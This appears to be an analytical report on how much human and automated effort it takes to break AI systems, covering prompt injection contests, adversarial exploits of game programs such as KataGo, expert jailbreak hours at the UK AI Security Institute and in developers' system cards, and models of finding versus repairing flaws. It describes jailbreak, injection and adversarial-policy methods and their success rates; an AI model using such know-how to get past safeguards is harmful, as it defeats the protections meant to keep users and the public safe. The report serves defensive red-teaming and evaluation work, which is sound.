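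Even comparisons between types of attack can mislead. In the spring contest, hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%, by Zou and colleagues' measure, yet Kameron found hidden instructions much harder. Less able players may have mostly stayed with direct messages, which would lower the success rate for direct messages. Differences between the scenarios, or in the number of attempts per session, could have the same effect.

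### The later rounds of 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the prompt injection contest with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues reported the numbers of participants, attempts and breaks for the first round, but no public paper appears to have done so yet for these later ones. The best-documented success rates are therefore about a year old and describe models that developers have since replaced.

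The most recent contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026, with new scenarios each week until November 2. It had $300,000 in prizes, which was 7.5 times the pool of late 2025 and Gray Swan's largest ever, according to its *Latest News*. The models on the public platform now have their safeguards switched on, according to Fredrikson, and players attack them inside the kind of agent software that customers use. The results should therefore reflect deployed systems better than the 2025 figures do, but any change in success rates since 2025 could come from the safeguards as well as the models.

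Fredrikson says models have become substantially harder to break. He told Kahn that in the 2024 contest, players broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever player could usually break them within about a day. Attacks on agents now require more technical skill, and he says fewer people are both able and willing to make them. The platform's online community has about 15,000 members, but only 464 people took part in the late-2025 contest, so the size of the community is a poor predictor of how much effort a model will face.

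An attacker can break most scenarios even when few individual attempts succeed. When Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model with an automated attacker that had up to 200 attempts per scenario, few prompt injection attempts worked, but the attacker broke most scenarios. This fits simple probability, since 200 independent attempts with a 1% success rate each have an 87% chance of producing at least one break.

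Tests with a fixed attack can make models appear much more resistant. Reflection also planted one standard message in the material that various agents read. Several 2026 models followed it less than 1% of the time, while Beam followed it 3.1% of the time on one test and 3.6% on another. Reflection notes that these results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt, as contest players do.

A long run of failures by real people is better evidence, but only about the kinds of attack they tried. Willison (2026) discussed a challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed. He thought developers' training of their models had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate for attempts like these below 0.05% at 95% confidence, but an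 attacker with a better method could succeed much more often.

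## Organized preparation against game-playing programs

A game's rules make it clear when a person has beaten a program, whereas judges in a jailbreak contest have to decide what counts as a break. The program's owner can also freeze it, so that everyone attacks the same target for days or months. Since the 1990s, people have played well-known matches against chess, poker, Dota 2 and Go programs. They have had very different amounts of time, access to the programs and help from each other.

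A win against a game-playing program counts as a break, but it doesn't always reveal a flaw, because the person may have been the better player or just lucky. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) uses a test that separates these cases. If an attacker beats the program, the program beats ordinary opponents, and those opponents beat the attacker, then the attacker must be exploiting a specific weakness, since general skill can't explain all three results.

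### Chess with and without a copy

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat an early version of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. IBM didn't show him the new version's practice games, and its engineers could adjust the program between games. So Kasparov had to find weaknesses during the six games, and a weakness he found in one game might be gone by the next.

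Vladimir Kramnik had far better access when he played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The developers froze the program beforehand and gave him a copy, which he practised against for several months. If a game went beyond 56 moves, he could stop for the night and analyse the position with his copy. The eight-game match ended 4–4.

Kramnik won games 2 and 3 with anti-computer tactics. Programs of that period looked ahead to a certain depth and then estimated who was winning. A player could beat them by avoiding sharp exchanges and building an advantage so slowly that it became visible only beyond that depth. A player could also make a strange early move that wasn't in the program's opening book, its stored list of good first moves.

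Kramnik then blundered and lost game 5. In game 6 he gave up a piece to start an attack, although computers were at their best when defending against such attacks. He resigned in a position he could probably have drawn. He had learned how to win from months with the copy, but he still had to carry out the plan without mistakes.

The two matches differed in hardware as well as access, since Deep Blue was a specialised machine and Deep Fritz ran on commercial hardware. Kramnik's 2006 rematch with Deep Fritz is a fairer comparison. He again had a copy in advance, but the program was a newer version, and he lost 4–2 without winning a game.

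Faster computers explain only part of this change. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so searching one move further ahead takes 35 times as much work, or about six times with ideal pruning of bad lines. At six times per move, a computer 1,000 times faster searches only about four moves further. Programs also became better at choosing which lines to search and at evaluating the resulting positions. They missed fewer slow plans, and a person had to play accurately for longer to make one work. Strange opening moves also stopped working, because a strong program gains more from the weakened position than it loses by leaving its stored openings.

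People can still beat a top chess engine if it gives odds, for example by starting without a knight. Volunteers have put versions of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero online that play this way. Odds games could be useful for studying adversarial effort. Almost nobody beats a top engine on equal terms, so success rates can't be used to compare beginners at the task with people who have prepared for months. With the right handicap, people win some of the time, and researchers could measure how much a hundred hours of practice against a fixed version of the engine raises their win rate.

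### Two poker matches

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount they have. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built two programs to play it and matched each against four leading professionals.

| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands played | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Length of match | two weeks | 20 days |
| Winner | professionals, by $732,713 in chips | Libratus, by $1,766,250 in chips |
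| Margin per 100 hands, in big blinds | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Statistically significant? | no | yes |

A big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets and was $100 in these matches. The 2015 margin per 100 hands is calculated from the totals.

The win over Claudico was less conclusive than the chip count suggests. According to The Robot Report, Bjorn Li won $529,033, most of the four professionals' total, while Jason Les lost $80,482. Carnegie Mellon University called the match a statistical tie. The developers tried different versions of Claudico's software during the match, and the professionals' advantage was smaller in the second half.

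The researchers then scrapped Claudico and started again, according to Communications of the ACM. Les and Dong Kim returned in 2017 to face Libratus, along with Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. Each night the four reviewed that day's hands together, using data from the university, to look for weaknesses. After six days they were within $50,000 of Libratus. They agreed to reraise on every hand, because they had reason to think reraises of a particular size would work well. Engadget's *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017) reports that the plan backfired, partly through bad luck.

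The players shared their findings even though the prize rules gave them little reason to help each other. As Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain, each player was guaranteed $20,000, and another $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. A tip that helped everyone equally would leave all the payments unchanged, and one that helped only the others would cost the player who gave it money.

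### Discovery against overnight repair

Libratus had a precomputed strategy for the early part of each hand, which covered a limited set of bet sizes. It treated a bet in between as the nearest covered size, so its response to a $150 bet could be wrong if the strategy covered only $100 and $200.

The researchers used the professionals' own bets to find these gaps. After each day's play, the software selected several bet sizes from the first betting round, based on how often the four had used them and how far each was from a size already in its strategy. It computed responses overnight and added those that were ready by morning. Later in a hand, Libratus computed a response to the exact bet during play, so it had less need for overnight repairs to those rounds.

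This method worked against the professionals' teamwork. If all four used the same promising bet size, they could test it four times as fast, but they also moved it up the list for repair. In TribLive's *How a pokerbot beat four of the best players in the world*, Kim said the players were "literally one step behind Libratus every day".

The average number of weaknesses attackers can use at any moment is the number they find per day multiplied by the number of days each one stays open. If they find one every two days and each lasts one day, they have something to exploit only half the time. If each lasts ten days, they have five to choose from. Attackers can therefore find weaknesses at a steady pace and still lose because the owner has sped up repairs.

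The professionals also needed time to learn whether an apparent weakness was real. The published significance level implies that results varied by about 14 big blinds per hand. With that much luck, an exploit that gained half a big blind per hand would need about 3,000 hands to show up clearly, or half a day's play for all four. One that gained a tenth of a big blind per hand would need about 75,000 hands, or more than 12 days. The professionals also lacked the statistics display they normally used online, so they often continued with a doubtful plan until they could study the data at night.

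How much the repairs contributed to the result is less certain. If the hands were spread evenly over the 20 days, Libratus won about 1.4 big blinds per 100 hands in the first six days and 20 in the remaining fourteen. Luck alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time, and more often if we account for splitting the match at the humans' best moment. The players were also tired by the end, and Kim thought he had played badly. A second match with the repairs switched off would have separated these explanations, but Brown and Sandholm did not run one.

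### Dota 2 in 2017 and 2019

Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI first built a bot for the one-on-one version and showed it at the game's main tournament in August 2017. The bot won 26 of the 27 games against professionals that OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists for that month, excluding one series against an older version of the bot.

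The one loss was to a player called Pajkatt, who bought an unusual item early in the game. The bot had never trained against anyone who did that. OpenAI added the item to its training and fixed the weakness within days.

OpenAI then let people at the tournament try to beat the bot by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. The game's publisher offered prizes to the first 50 winners, and htxt reports that people had claimed all of them by the end of the night. The crowd doesn't seem to have won a much larger share of its games than the professionals did. Fifty wins in 1,000 games is 5%, though there may have been more wins than prizes, and the professionals' one win in 27 is about 4%. But the crowd played many more games, which gave it more chances to find something that worked.

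The successful methods fell into three types, so at least 50 wins against the bot came from about three flaws. In the first, the player lured the computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. In the second, the player bought two items that made their character fast enough for an early kill. The third took real skill, because the player had to land several attacks in quick succession at the very start.

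OpenAI Five, OpenAI's five-player Dota 2 system, had just beaten the world champions when OpenAI let anyone play against it from April 18 to 21, 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

The resulting win rate of 99.4% includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. People won 1.0% of the 4,117 games they finished. If a finished game lasted 45 minutes, they spent about 15,400 person-hours on these games, or roughly 370 for each win. This excludes time spent planning and watching each other play.

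WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so everyone faced the same version throughout and could repeat what worked. People catalogued the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord. Even so, GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the players' first win came only after 459 games, more than six hours into the event.

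One team beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bots ten times, accounting for 24% of the bots' 42 losses. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team's members avoided fights and attacked along separate routes. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins in total, so at least 24 of them won only once. If a published strategy had been easy to follow, many more teams should have won repeatedly. The strategy that won ten times probably needed skill and coordination that most players didn't have.

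OpenAI Five was harder to beat than the 2017 bot, but better training may not be the only reason. One person could exploit a weakness alone in the 2017 bot's one-on-one game, whereas five strangers have to coordinate to exploit one in the team game. OpenAI also thought that some of the tricks used against the 2017 bot wouldn't count as exploits in the team game.

### The hidden weakness in KataGo

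In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and they capture an opponent's group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses they found in it, despite about three years of public use.

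Researchers looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary could test how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the network's internal values. It trained only to beat KataGo, first against early versions and later against stronger ones that searched further ahead.

The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The trick worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost every game.

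The researchers repeated the search against the repaired program and found a much more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

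One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, the strongest available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Finding the ring weakness cost about $53,000 in computing, assuming $1 per GPU-hour. Once the adversary's games were available, others could use the weakness after some study and practice. Several Go players have since used it to beat other top programs.

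### Retraining KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the retrained program, which examined 4,096 positions per move.

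Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and stronger defences. For one defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The table gives the computing used for each attack as a share of the total used to train its target.

| Target | Attack | Attacker's share of computing | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
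|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with rule against early passing | Ring | 14% | 4,096 | 96% |
| Retrained by its developers, December 2023 | Tricking KataGo into giving away two stones | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| After nine rounds | New ring, from an attacker outside the rounds | under 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New ring, from the final round's attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |

Retraining made attacks on the full-strength KataGo considerably harder but didn't stop them, so the falling shares in the first three rows don't mean that the program became easier to beat. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the attacker from outside the rounds won only 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won nearly all its games at that setting.

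In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo against them. But each repair covered little beyond the attack that prompted it. KataGo's developer later added positions from two of the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move.

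They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer to test whether the network type caused the weakness. An adversary beat the new program in 78% of games, again with a ring. An expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand.

It is unclear whether these rings count as one flaw. A human who has learned to defend against one can easily defend against the rest. But retraining KataGo against one ring left it vulnerable to others, so under the CVE Program's rule on independent fixes they are separate flaws. By that rule there may be very many, and repairing them one at a time could take years.

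### The effect of a frozen copy

Attackers who have a copy of a program can test ideas and fail in private. The poker professionals risked chips and showed Libratus's developers what they were trying every time they tested an idea. Kramnik, by contrast, could lose to his copy of Deep Fritz for months without consequence, and everything he learned would still apply in the match. The KataGo adversary depended even more on a copy, because it needed far more games than any owner would let a stranger play.

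Withholding a copy of a program may not help much if a similar program is public. The KataGo adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained on either. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. A person who understood the method did better, because they could adapt it to the new opponent's play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues' expert beat Leela Zero, and other people used the ring against FineArt, a program whose code isn't public.

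### The matches compared

| Match | Access beforehand | Time or games | People | Sharing | Repair during play | Outcome for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | No copy or recent games | 6 games | Kasparov and helpers | Within his team | Yes | Lost 3½–2½ |
| Deep Fritz, 2002 | Copy for months | 8 games | Kramnik and helpers | Within his team | No | Drew 4–4 |
| Claudico, 2015 | No copy | 80,000 hands | 4 | Unclear | Yes | Ahead, but not significantly |
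| Libratus, 2017 | No copy | 120,000 hands | 4 | Every night | Every night | Lost clearly |
| Dota 2 bot, 2017 | Public play | Over 1,000 games | A crowd | Some | Between matches with professionals | Won all 50 prizes |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | Public play | About 15,400 person-hours | About 15,000 | Online | No | Won 42 of 7,257 |
| KataGo-based bot, 2022 | Copy of KataGo | 2,223 GPU-days, then one expert's study | 1 | Learned from the adversary's games | No | Won 14 of 15 |

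These cases can't yield a scaling exponent, because every row has a different target. The matches are also well known because a champion lost or a weakness was surprising. Someone who prepared for months against a less famous program and found nothing would probably not appear in a table like this.

The 2019 Dota 2 event comes closest to a usable dataset, because thousands of teams played against one frozen program. According to WIN.gg, three teams had beaten it after the first 1,000 games, and Berner and colleagues report that 29 had done so by the end. If the number of winning teams grows as a power of the number of games played, these two points imply an exponent of about 1.1. But because the first point includes only three teams, the exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.9, so returns could be strongly falling or strongly rising. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing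 the time and result of every game.

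## How many expert hours the best-defended models withstand

A single harmful answer from an AI model may be of little use to an attacker, so testers who worry about serious misuse often measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

The standard is high because a task such as making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this using their most successful participant's results. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If only detailed answers were useful, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real attackers could retry a failed step or look the answer up elsewhere, so their chances would be better. But an attack that works nearly every time is far more dangerous than one that works about half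 the time.

The hours also depend on who attacks, what access they have and what counts as success. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a specialist red team that tests models from most leading developers, so an hour of its time probably achieves more than an hour of a typical bounty hunter's. Developers may explain their safeguards to testers or switch some of them off, which shortens the search for a jailbreak. They may also ban ordinary users who keep trying, and a test without bans leaves out that obstacle. AISI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests. Its jailbreaks have reliably extracted prohibited information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

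### The AI Security Institute's times

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team, adds two comparisons to AISI's times of ten minutes and over seven hours.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, both attacked for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, attacked for other harms and for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
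| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The second row is the best evidence about the cause of the gap, because the model and the attackers were the same. Davies attributes the gap to developers' targeted investment in guarding against biological misuse. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a model is very hard to jailbreak while people on social media post its harmful answers on other topics.

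More capable models don't seem to be much safer without such investment. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Attackers broke open-weight models very quickly, and developers can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, in about six hours. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

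Safeguards may have improved even though six hours is close to the earlier figure of seven. AISI thinks that harms with few legitimate uses are easier to guard against, and security professionals have many legitimate reasons to ask about hacking. The attackers had also improved. Davies says that the red team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress.

It's also unclear how many people the six hours on GPT-5.5 cover. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts work together to attack another model, using automated software. If four people each spent six hours on GPT-5.5, the effort was 24 person-hours plus whatever the software did.

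### One time is a single draw

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", and chance alone makes it rough. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and needs m hours on average. The search then has a 2.5% chance of taking less than 0.025m hours and a 2.5% chance of taking more than 3.7m hours. If one search took seven hours, the 95% confidence interval for m therefore runs from about 2 hours (7/3.7) to about 280 hours (7/0.025).

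Ratios between two times are similarly uncertain. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, the chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + k)

For a ratio of 40, the chance is about 2.4%, or 5% if either model could be the harder one. For a ratio of 10, it is 9%, or 18% in either direction. So the fortyfold difference is unlikely to be luck, but the tenfold difference between developers could be.

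Choosing the most striking pair from many tests would weaken this evidence. Even if ten models were equally hard, the longest time would average 2.9 times the mean and the shortest a tenth of it, a ratio of 29. AISI has studied more than 30 systems, and Davies presents the pair as an example.

The formula also assumes that both times measure the same kind of search, but only the seven-hour attack required a new jailbreak. The first system had failed to block an attack that was already public, which makes a real difference between the systems more likely. But it also means that the ratio of 40 doesn't compare how long it took to invent an attack on each system.

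Timing more attackers would give a better estimate of how long a model withstands expert attack. If ten experts each attacked the same model separately until they succeeded, the average of their times would usually be within a factor of about two of the true mean. For a model that takes seven hours to break on average, this would require about 70 expert hours. Colleagues from one team know the same methods, so their times would be less informative than those of strangers.

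### The Constitutional Classifiers program

Sharma and colleagues' private program used a much larger and more varied group. They chose 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They counted 183 participants as active, meaning that each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks from the classifiers.

The participants had some advantages over real attackers. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the program they could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Real attackers often couldn't tell whether a technical answer was correct.

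The program paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys. Participants earned about $20 an hour for their attacks, based on the mean estimate of 4,720 hours. An answer passed once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to seek more detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

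Nine of the 113 reports got more than six of the ten questions answered at the half-detail standard, and none got more than five answered at full detail. The questions varied in difficulty. At half detail, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest. That is about one successful report per 150 hours of the whole group's work for the easiest question and one per 1,200 for the hardest. A tester who had chosen ten questions like the easiest might well have found a universal jailbreak.

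Even the partial successes were probably less serious than they looked. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best reports mainly exploited the automatic grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those from an unguarded model.

The bigger limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which few customers would accept. The researchers then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the 4,720 hours were spent attacking the prototype and are little evidence of how long the later version would last.

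In the public demonstration that followed, participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to pass eight levels. Four teams succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with the private result, because a crowd that finds one universal jailbreak per 4,000 hours on average would have a 31% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, and no attack got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. The system refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This is better evidence than the first program's larger number of hours because it comes from safeguards that a company could deploy.

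These totals are hundreds of times larger than AISI's five to seven hours, but that doesn't mean the classifiers were hundreds of times stronger. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and Davies says the team found and reported attacks when it worked with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers. A small group of specialists can evidently succeed where a crowd working much longer does not, so crowd hours and specialist hours should not be added together.

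### Estimating hours from activity logs

Sharma and colleagues estimated hours by dividing time into fixed-length blocks, counting the blocks in which each person used the system, and multiplying that count by the block length.

The result depends heavily on the length of the block. If somebody sends messages at 2:01, 2:04 and 2:31, that counts as 10 minutes of work with five-minute blocks but an hour with half-hour blocks.

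The researchers therefore paid active participants $50 per survey to report their own hours, and told them that the payment didn't depend on the answer. They fitted the log estimates to 69 of these answers. The published figures don't quite match, because the reported total of almost $3,000 would cover slightly fewer than 60 surveys at $50 each. Repeating the calculation on random redraws of the data (bootstrapping) gave a 90% interval whose upper end is 2.3 times its lower end.

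The interval allows for chance differences between the people surveyed, but not for errors they all share. If everyone overstated their hours by 25%, the mean would fall to about 3,800 and the lower end of the interval would fall from about 3,200 to about 2,600, below the "over 3,000" in the paper's summary. Sharma and colleagues warn that self-reports may have made the estimate too high. People who answer surveys may also plan more carefully than people who don't, in which case applying their ratio of work to messages to everyone would overstate the total.

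An error of this size matters little when comparing thousands of hours with seven, but it matters more when comparing campaigns of similar size. For example, the totals for the private program and the public demonstration differ by less than the uncertainty in the private program's total.

### Hours in recent system cards

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, report testing effort in several different units.

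For Anthropic's Fable 5, released in 2026, SecurityWeek reports an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours, in addition to internal testing and independent red-teaming. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a different standard from universality, because a jailbreak could be universal without being critical, or the reverse.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures the model's resistance to automated attackers as a function of how many attempts they get. The model passes a test of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that responds safely 99% of the time would pass a test of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. This measure is closer to a real attacker's position than an average refusal rate, and anyone can use it to compare two models at the same n. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI cites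 human experts and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, but GPU-hours can't be converted into person-hours.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment by a biosecurity organisation. The assessment took at most 18 days, from first access to the final report, but the report doesn't list the hours worked.

| System | Attackers and access | Effort | Standard | Result |
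|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers | 183 invited participants who knew the design | about 4,720 hours | Ten questions answered at half detail | No universal jailbreak |
| Classifiers, public demonstration | 339 volunteers | about 3,700 hours | Eight levels passed | One universal jailbreak |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Bounty participants | over 1,700 hours | Eight questions answered in detail | No universal jailbreak |
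| GPT-5.5 | AISI's experts | about 6 hours | All the malicious cyber requests supplied | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | External bounty hunters | over 1,000 hours | Universal jailbreak | None found |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's assessment | no hours attached to the finding | Critical-severity jailbreak | No evidence of one |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attackers, production safeguards off | a set number of attempts | Unsafe help in any attempt | Better than earlier models |
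| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio, several safeguard settings | 18 calendar days | Model helps with evading biological screening | Early version without classifiers rarely refused; all versions with full safeguards refused |

The access column can matter more than the hours. The same underlying GPT-6.2 Astra model either rarely refused or always refused, depending on its safeguards. Anthropic sells one model under two names for this reason. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can use Mythos for work in those fields. If experts spent a thousand hours on Fable without finding a jailbreak, that would not show what someone could do with a Mythos customer's stolen login.

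What an attacker gains also varies. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5's classifiers pass the cyber requests they detect to an older model, Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 has broken a safeguard but hasn't obtained Fable 5's greater abilities. A tester needs to decide in advance whether that counts as a successful attack.

### Finding against repair

Each of these times applies to one version of a system, and developers usually change the system when they learn of a jailbreak. The New York Times reports that AISI shares its findings so that companies can fix the flaws. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but according to The Decoder, AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore apply to the version before those updates, and nobody outside the company measured how much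 harder the repaired one was to break.

As in the poker match against Libratus, attackers find weaknesses at one rate and the owner closes them at another. Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at random, one every F days on average, and that each stays open for r days. The share of the time that at least one is open is:

1 − exp(−r/F)

| Days until repair | One find every 10 days | One find every 50 days |
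|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 10 | 63% | 18% |
| 30 | 95% | 45% |

Only the ratio r/F matters, so making jailbreaks five times harder to find protects users as much as repairing them five times faster. But the owner can begin a repair only after learning about the jailbreak. A bounty hunter reports it, whereas a criminal may keep it secret for months. Fast repair gives little protection against secret attacks, so the owner has to make jailbreaks harder to find.

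Whether a repair does this depends on how much it covers. Suppose one easy method of attack has 20 variants and an expert finds each variant at a rate of one per 200 hours, which gives one jailbreak per 10 hours across all 20. Suppose ten harder methods each add one jailbreak per 500 hours. The combined rate is 0.12 jailbreaks per hour, so an expert who starts from scratch needs 8.3 hours on average to find a jailbreak.

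| What the owner repairs | Average hours to the next jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 |
| One variant of the easy method | 8.7 |
| All 20 variants | 50 |
| All 20 variants and one harder method | 56 |
| All 20 variants and five harder methods | 100 |

Blocking one variant of a method delays the next expert by only about 20 minutes, even if the reported attack fails every time the owner reruns it. Blocking the whole method makes the search six times longer. After that, removing the harder methods one at a time brings small gains, and the owner would do better with a defence that blocks several of them.

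Fable 5 shows that blocking one jailbreak technique may reveal little about how well a model resists others. Despite the 1,000-hour bounty, somebody found a technique that led the US government to impose export controls. Access to the model stopped on June 12, 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page kept by the software vendor Bike4Mind. The technique may not have been universal, so the bounty's result may still have been correct. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

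The 99% figure measures how well the classifier blocks a known technique, not how long an expert would need to find another.

It is also unclear how far OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra extended. SecureBio reported that an early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests on one test. It sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated version refused every request on that test. OpenAI had fixed the reported behaviour within about a week, but testing whether the fix went further would require requests that OpenAI hadn't seen.

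A new defence tends to look stronger than it is when tested on old attacks. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of their participants' prompts on several versions of the system. The success rate was about 14% against the model with its ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers. Their improved classifiers did better still, but they caution that nobody had designed those prompts to beat the improved version.

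For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduced each reported jailbreak, fixed it and tested again. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Retesting is useful because retraining can undo a fix. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse in its next models and adjusted what they refuse. Hours spent testing one model therefore don't automatically protect its successor.

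Tests give better evidence when the attackers' methods were not used in the repair. Half the prompts in one GPT-6 Astra test came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and the attackers in the multi-turn test were also new to the model. GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models in both tests, which suggests that its training did more than block known examples. OpenAI reports that the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra.

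A developer could measure the value of a repair by asking ten experts to attack the old version and ten others to attack the new one. If the average time to a jailbreak rose by a factor of about 2.5 or more, the increase would be unlikely to be due to luck. The developer could then ask a third group to attack the new version with the old jailbreak in hand. If they succeeded much faster than the experts who started from scratch, the repair probably blocked the reported jailbreak but left similar attacks open.

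## What automated attackers do to the value of human hours

An automated attacker is a program, usually built on a language model, that writes attacks, sends them and often uses the results to write better ones. It can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to plan one. It replaces human hours if it finds the same flaws that people would have found, but makes some of those hours more valuable if it needs people to supply ideas or work out which of its results are real.

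### A crowd against one algorithm

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers also ran a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each of which paired an AI agent with a task and sometimes a defence. In the search, one language model rewrote earlier attempts, and another scored the results.

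| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| Automated search, one run of up to 800 attempts per scenario | 69% |
| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| The two other individuals who tried all 29 | under 69% each |
| All participants together | 100% |

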